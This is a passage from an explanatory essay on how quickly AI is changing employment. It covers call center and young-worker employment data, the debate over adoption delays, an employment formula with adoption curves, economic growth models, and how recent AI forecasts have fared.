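Call centers offer more specific evidence, since answering routine questions is among the tasks chatbots do best. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then fell behind.

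Philippine industry figures show growth instead. The country's contact centers and related outsourcing firms had 1.62 million full-time employees in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and expected 1.73 million in 2026, according to Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*. Both sets of figures could be right. The global decline began in rich countries, and companies that cut jobs there may have moved some of the remaining work to the Philippines. The Philippine count also includes services such as accounting and human resources.

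AI may have displaced some workers in the Philippines even though the industry there grew. Its revenue rose by about 7% in 2025 and its workforce by about 4%, so revenue per worker rose, though higher prices may explain some of that. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points out that hiring might have been stronger without AI. It also cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every worker gained that much and the number of problems stayed the same, employers would need about 13% fewer people (1 / 1.15 = 0.87).

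### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, which processes pay for about one in six American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

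The 19% is the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations relative to the others. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). As with the telephone operators, most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say AI may have caused this pattern, but they do not claim to estimate its effect. The gap remains after they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

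Other American studies disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites research by Tucker that found industries exposed to AI hired fewer young people immediately after ChatGPT's release, although part of that trend may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis found rising employment in exposed sectors. A June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment.

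All of these studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do, without knowing which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard had more direct data because they linked their Danish survey to government records of each worker's pay and hours. Their difference-in-differences comparison of chatbot users with similar non-users ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut jobs or hiring more than other workplaces, even among the young.

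This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but comparing workplaces with and without chatbots would miss any losses that affected both equally. A company can lose work to AI even if it doesn't use AI itself, as freelance writers did when their clients turned to ChatGPT. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use and before the American gap widened from 15% to 19%. The same comparison with records from 2025 and 2026 would be a much stronger test of whether employers that use AI are now hiring fewer young people.

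## Using the delay to forecast AI's economic impact

If AI spreads through workplaces at the usual historical pace, it will probably cause moderate job losses over the next ten years. If it avoids most of the usual delays, the losses could be several times larger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that AI will spread at the usual pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

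### The case for a long delay

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers make models more capable, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that better models can't remove the limits on the later stages because those limits lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century equipment, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

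Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, so they say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. Only evidence about how people and organizations behave can test it. In one of their examples, quoted by The Deep View, decades-old statistical methods are still used to predict criminal and insurance risks. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise.

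Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is less convincing. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A product update removed this delay, so slow-changing human habits can't have been the main cause.

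Test scores may also make AI seem ready for a job before it is. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like the complicated work professionals do. If so, technical feasibility comes later than the scores suggest, as it did for radiology software.

Telephone switching is a popular precedent for slow AI adoption. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (2024) uses it to argue, reasonably, that companies will have to fit AI into everything around it. But the paper dates the main changeover to the 1960s and 1970s, although 60% of Bell telephones were already on dial by 1940. The precedent supports a delay of about twenty years better than one of seventy.

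### The case that AI will avoid it

People who expect faster change argue mainly that AI reaches workers through devices they already have, improves after an employer has adopted it, and may be able to redesign the work itself. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster, takes the last idea furthest in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people think too much about how clever one model will be and overlook that AIs "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed."

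Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deliver a new AI capability to users instantly, but they think this makes adoption only slightly faster. They probably underestimate the effect on work done on a computer. Expensive or long-lived equipment caused many of the past delays, but a chatbot runs on devices that workers already have. Equipment is still an obstacle to automating physical work.

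**Improvement after purchase.** An employer who subscribes to an AI service avoids owning an outdated machine, but the way it has reorganized work around the AI can still become outdated. Suppose a company spends $150,000 reorganizing around a model. At a discount rate of 8%, this costs about $22,000 a year if the new arrangement lasts ten years, but about $84,000 a year if better models make it obsolete after two. Rapid progress can therefore give employers a reason to wait, even when the AI is almost free.

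AI can already write some of the software needed to reorganize a business, and it may eventually plan the whole reorganization. In 2025 people were still needed, and OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the farm equipment maker John Deere to help fit its models into their work. Even a perfect plan depends on customers, suppliers and regulators going along with it.

A fully automated company would have no old organization to convert, much like new factories designed around electric motors. It would still need time to win customers. A company with 1% of a market that doubled its sales every year would need between five and six years to reach half the market, and more than eleven if each doubling took two years. It would also need the same licenses as its competitors. Under current rules, for example, Medicare wouldn't pay an AI-run radiology practice for its readings, even if the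 practice could run a thousand copies of its best image-reading model.

| Cause of past delays | What AI removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive, long-lived equipment | Most of it, for work on a computer | Vehicles, buildings, robots and sensors |
| Waiting for a better machine | The risk of buying an outdated machine | The risk of reorganizing around an outdated model |
| Reorganizing work | Some of the planning and programming | Testing, customers' habits and other companies' systems |
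| Laws, liability and contracts | Nothing directly | Licenses, required signatures and union rules |
| Growing demand | Nothing | Possibly faster growth, as prices fall |

Each side is right about some kinds of work. Freelance writing faced almost none of the obstacles in the right-hand column, while hospitals face several. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without human help, though they don't expect self-improvement to overcome obstacles outside the technology.

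### From adoption to employment

A forecaster can turn a view about delay into a number of jobs. Let *s* be the share of an occupation's labor that AI replaces where employers have fully adopted it, and *A* the share of the work where they have done so. Let λ be labor's share of the cost of the service and ε its demand elasticity. Employment, as a multiple of its level before AI, is then

(1 − *s*A)(1 − λ*s*A)^(−ε)

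The first factor is the labor still needed for each unit of work, and the second is the growth in demand as the price falls. The formula assumes that employers pass on all their savings to customers, and it leaves out the cost of the AI.

In this example, AI replaces half of an occupation's labor (*s* = 0.5), and labor makes up 60% of the cost (λ = 0.6). The table shows the results ten years after technical feasibility for three logistic adoption curves. Each curve reaches its midpoint after half the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% adoption.

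| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Adoption after ten years | Employment if ε = 0.5 | Employment if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 1.02 |

With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the occupation loses 39% of its jobs on the fast adoption curve and 9% on the slow one. With an elasticity of 2, employment hardly changes on any of the curves, and even at full adoption it is only 2% above its original level. The speed of adoption matters for jobs only if demand responds weakly to price.

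The twenty-year curve is a reasonable starting point because most innovations in the large historical samples took between 15 and 30 years to cover the same range. The eight-year curve suits work with few of the obstacles above, and the forty-year curve suits work that depends on old infrastructure or a required signature. Choosing a curve for each kind of work is better than choosing one for a whole occupation, because a single curve for "writers" would be too slow for website copy and probably too fast for novels.

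Some of the formula's simplifications make a large difference:

- **The cost of AI.** If AI costs half as much as the labor it replaces, prices fall by only half as much. At full adoption with an elasticity of 2, employment then drops to 0.69 of its original level instead of staying about the same.
- **A slow start.** All three curves begin at 10% adoption in the year of feasibility. If the twenty-year curve starts five years late, adoption after ten years is 25%, the same as on the forty-year curve.
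- **Better models.** AI may replace more of the labor over time. If *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while adoption is 50%, employment falls from 0.81 to 0.69. Adoption surveys would miss this change entirely.

If AI can replace all of the labor, as the automatic elevator did, growth in demand won't save the jobs.

### What growth models assume about delay

Economists who model AI's effect on the whole economy usually treat delay differently. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into tasks that people or machines can do. In their model, a company switches a task to machines as soon as they become cheaper than people, so there is no lag between the break-even point and adoption.

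When a firm switches from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the savings come afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business as a whole have improved faster than workers by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, with wages and machine rents unchanged, a machine that initially matched a worker's cost would be about 30% cheaper after ten years.

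In this model, large economic gains take a long time because of *weak links*, the tasks that machines still can't do cheaply. If companies automated some tasks so well that their output became unlimited, total output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *c*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where *c* is those tasks' share of all costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which means that more of one task is a poor substitute for another. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited output of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth.

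These results depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output. The value of 0.3 is close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and the human work that follows it, but both figures describe work as companies organize it now. If companies can rearrange their work to need less of the scarce tasks, σ should be higher in the long run.

Jones and Tonetti use the model to project that if machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would exceed 6% a year by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth can't speed up much until automation has removed the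 vast majority of the weak links.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links are the main reason economists and AI optimists disagree. Bayesian Investor makes the optimists' case in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% growth and in less than three at 30%. Bayesian Investor gives 13% as the growth rate in 2040 under Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and the figures have changed between versions of their paper.

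*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, is based on computing power instead of past automation. It assumes that AI can do more tasks as developers use more *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks, from the level where AI first matters to the economy to the level where it can do every task. If the second level is 10,000 times the first, AI takes four years to get from one to the other when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and more than eight when it grows threefold.

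*GATE* includes some delay, because building data centers and other equipment quickly costs more than building them slowly. But the model assumes a single planner makes every decision for the good of the whole economy, so no company has to persuade its staff or customers. By default, displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. The model also leaves out rules that protect particular occupations, such as judges and lawyers. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that easy movement between tasks could make the economic impact look too fast. They also leave out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could make the impact look too slow.

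A forecaster can treat the date when *GATE* automates a task as the break-even date and then apply one of the adoption curves. Doing the same with Jones and Tonetti's business projection would probably count the delay twice, because they estimated how fast machines improve partly from the share of tasks that companies had actually automated, which rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If companies adopted machines years after doing so became worthwhile, that delay is already included in the estimate as slower improvement.

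Neither model is much use for predicting which workers will lose their jobs. Jones and Tonetti assume that everyone displaced from one task finds work on another, so output could grow slowly even while a particular occupation loses jobs rapidly.

### What AI researchers and government economists expect

Surveys of AI researchers seem to show a large gap between capability and automation. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

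Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the 69-year difference is not an estimate of the automation lag. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be nearly the same. They probably differ because the wording strongly affects the answers, or because people find it harder to imagine a machine doing a whole job than each of its tasks.

The researchers have also greatly underestimated how fast capability would advance. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October.

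Government forecasters start from jobs instead of capabilities. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) that technology will change employment as gradually as it has in the past. It says its methods are not designed for rapid change. It also assumes full employment in 2034, so its projections can show jobs moving between occupations but not AI causing mass unemployment.

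| Occupation | Projected change in employment, 2024–34 |
|---|---|
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −5.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.9% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +0.2% |
| Technical writers | +0.9% |
| Interpreters and translators | +1.7% |
| Graphic designers | +2.1% |
| All occupations | +3.1% |

The Bureau names all of these occupations as ones that AI is likely to affect. (It also projects growth of 2.7% for radiologists, less than the 5% that CNN reported for radiology.)

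The employment formula shows roughly how slow an adoption curve these projections imply. Suppose the number of claims adjusters would have grown by 3.1% without AI, like employment as a whole, and use the same values as before with an elasticity of 0.5. The projected fall of 5.1% then means that AI replaces about 11% of their labor by 2034. If AI can replace half the labor wherever insurers fully adopt it, adoption would be about 22%, slightly less than the forty-year curve reaches after ten years. That is possible, but very slow for office work on a computer. The Bureau's projection that the number of bank tellers would rise slightly in the 2010s is another reason to treat these figures as the cautious end of the range.

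### How recent forecasts have done

In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

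Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year early. Both predictions were too low, though they were higher than most people's.

Forecasts of AI use and revenue were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year, which may have been too optimistic.

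Forecasts for the wider economy have held up best so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there haven't been any. This is only weak evidence that adoption takes longer than technical progress, because "no large effect yet" is an easy prediction to get right over 18 months, and Todd's comparison covers jobs in much less detail than capability and revenue. Revenue is also a poor substitute for employment data, since a company can spend heavily on AI while keeping all its staff, and a client can replace a freelancer with a free chatbot.

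Forecasters should therefore move their dates for technical feasibility earlier, but they have less reason to assume faster adoption after that. Assuming faster adoption changes the forecast much more. On the twenty-year curve with an elasticity of 0.5, moving feasibility three years earlier lowers employment at the end of the decade from 81% to 75% of its original level. Switching to the eight-year curve lowers it to 61%.
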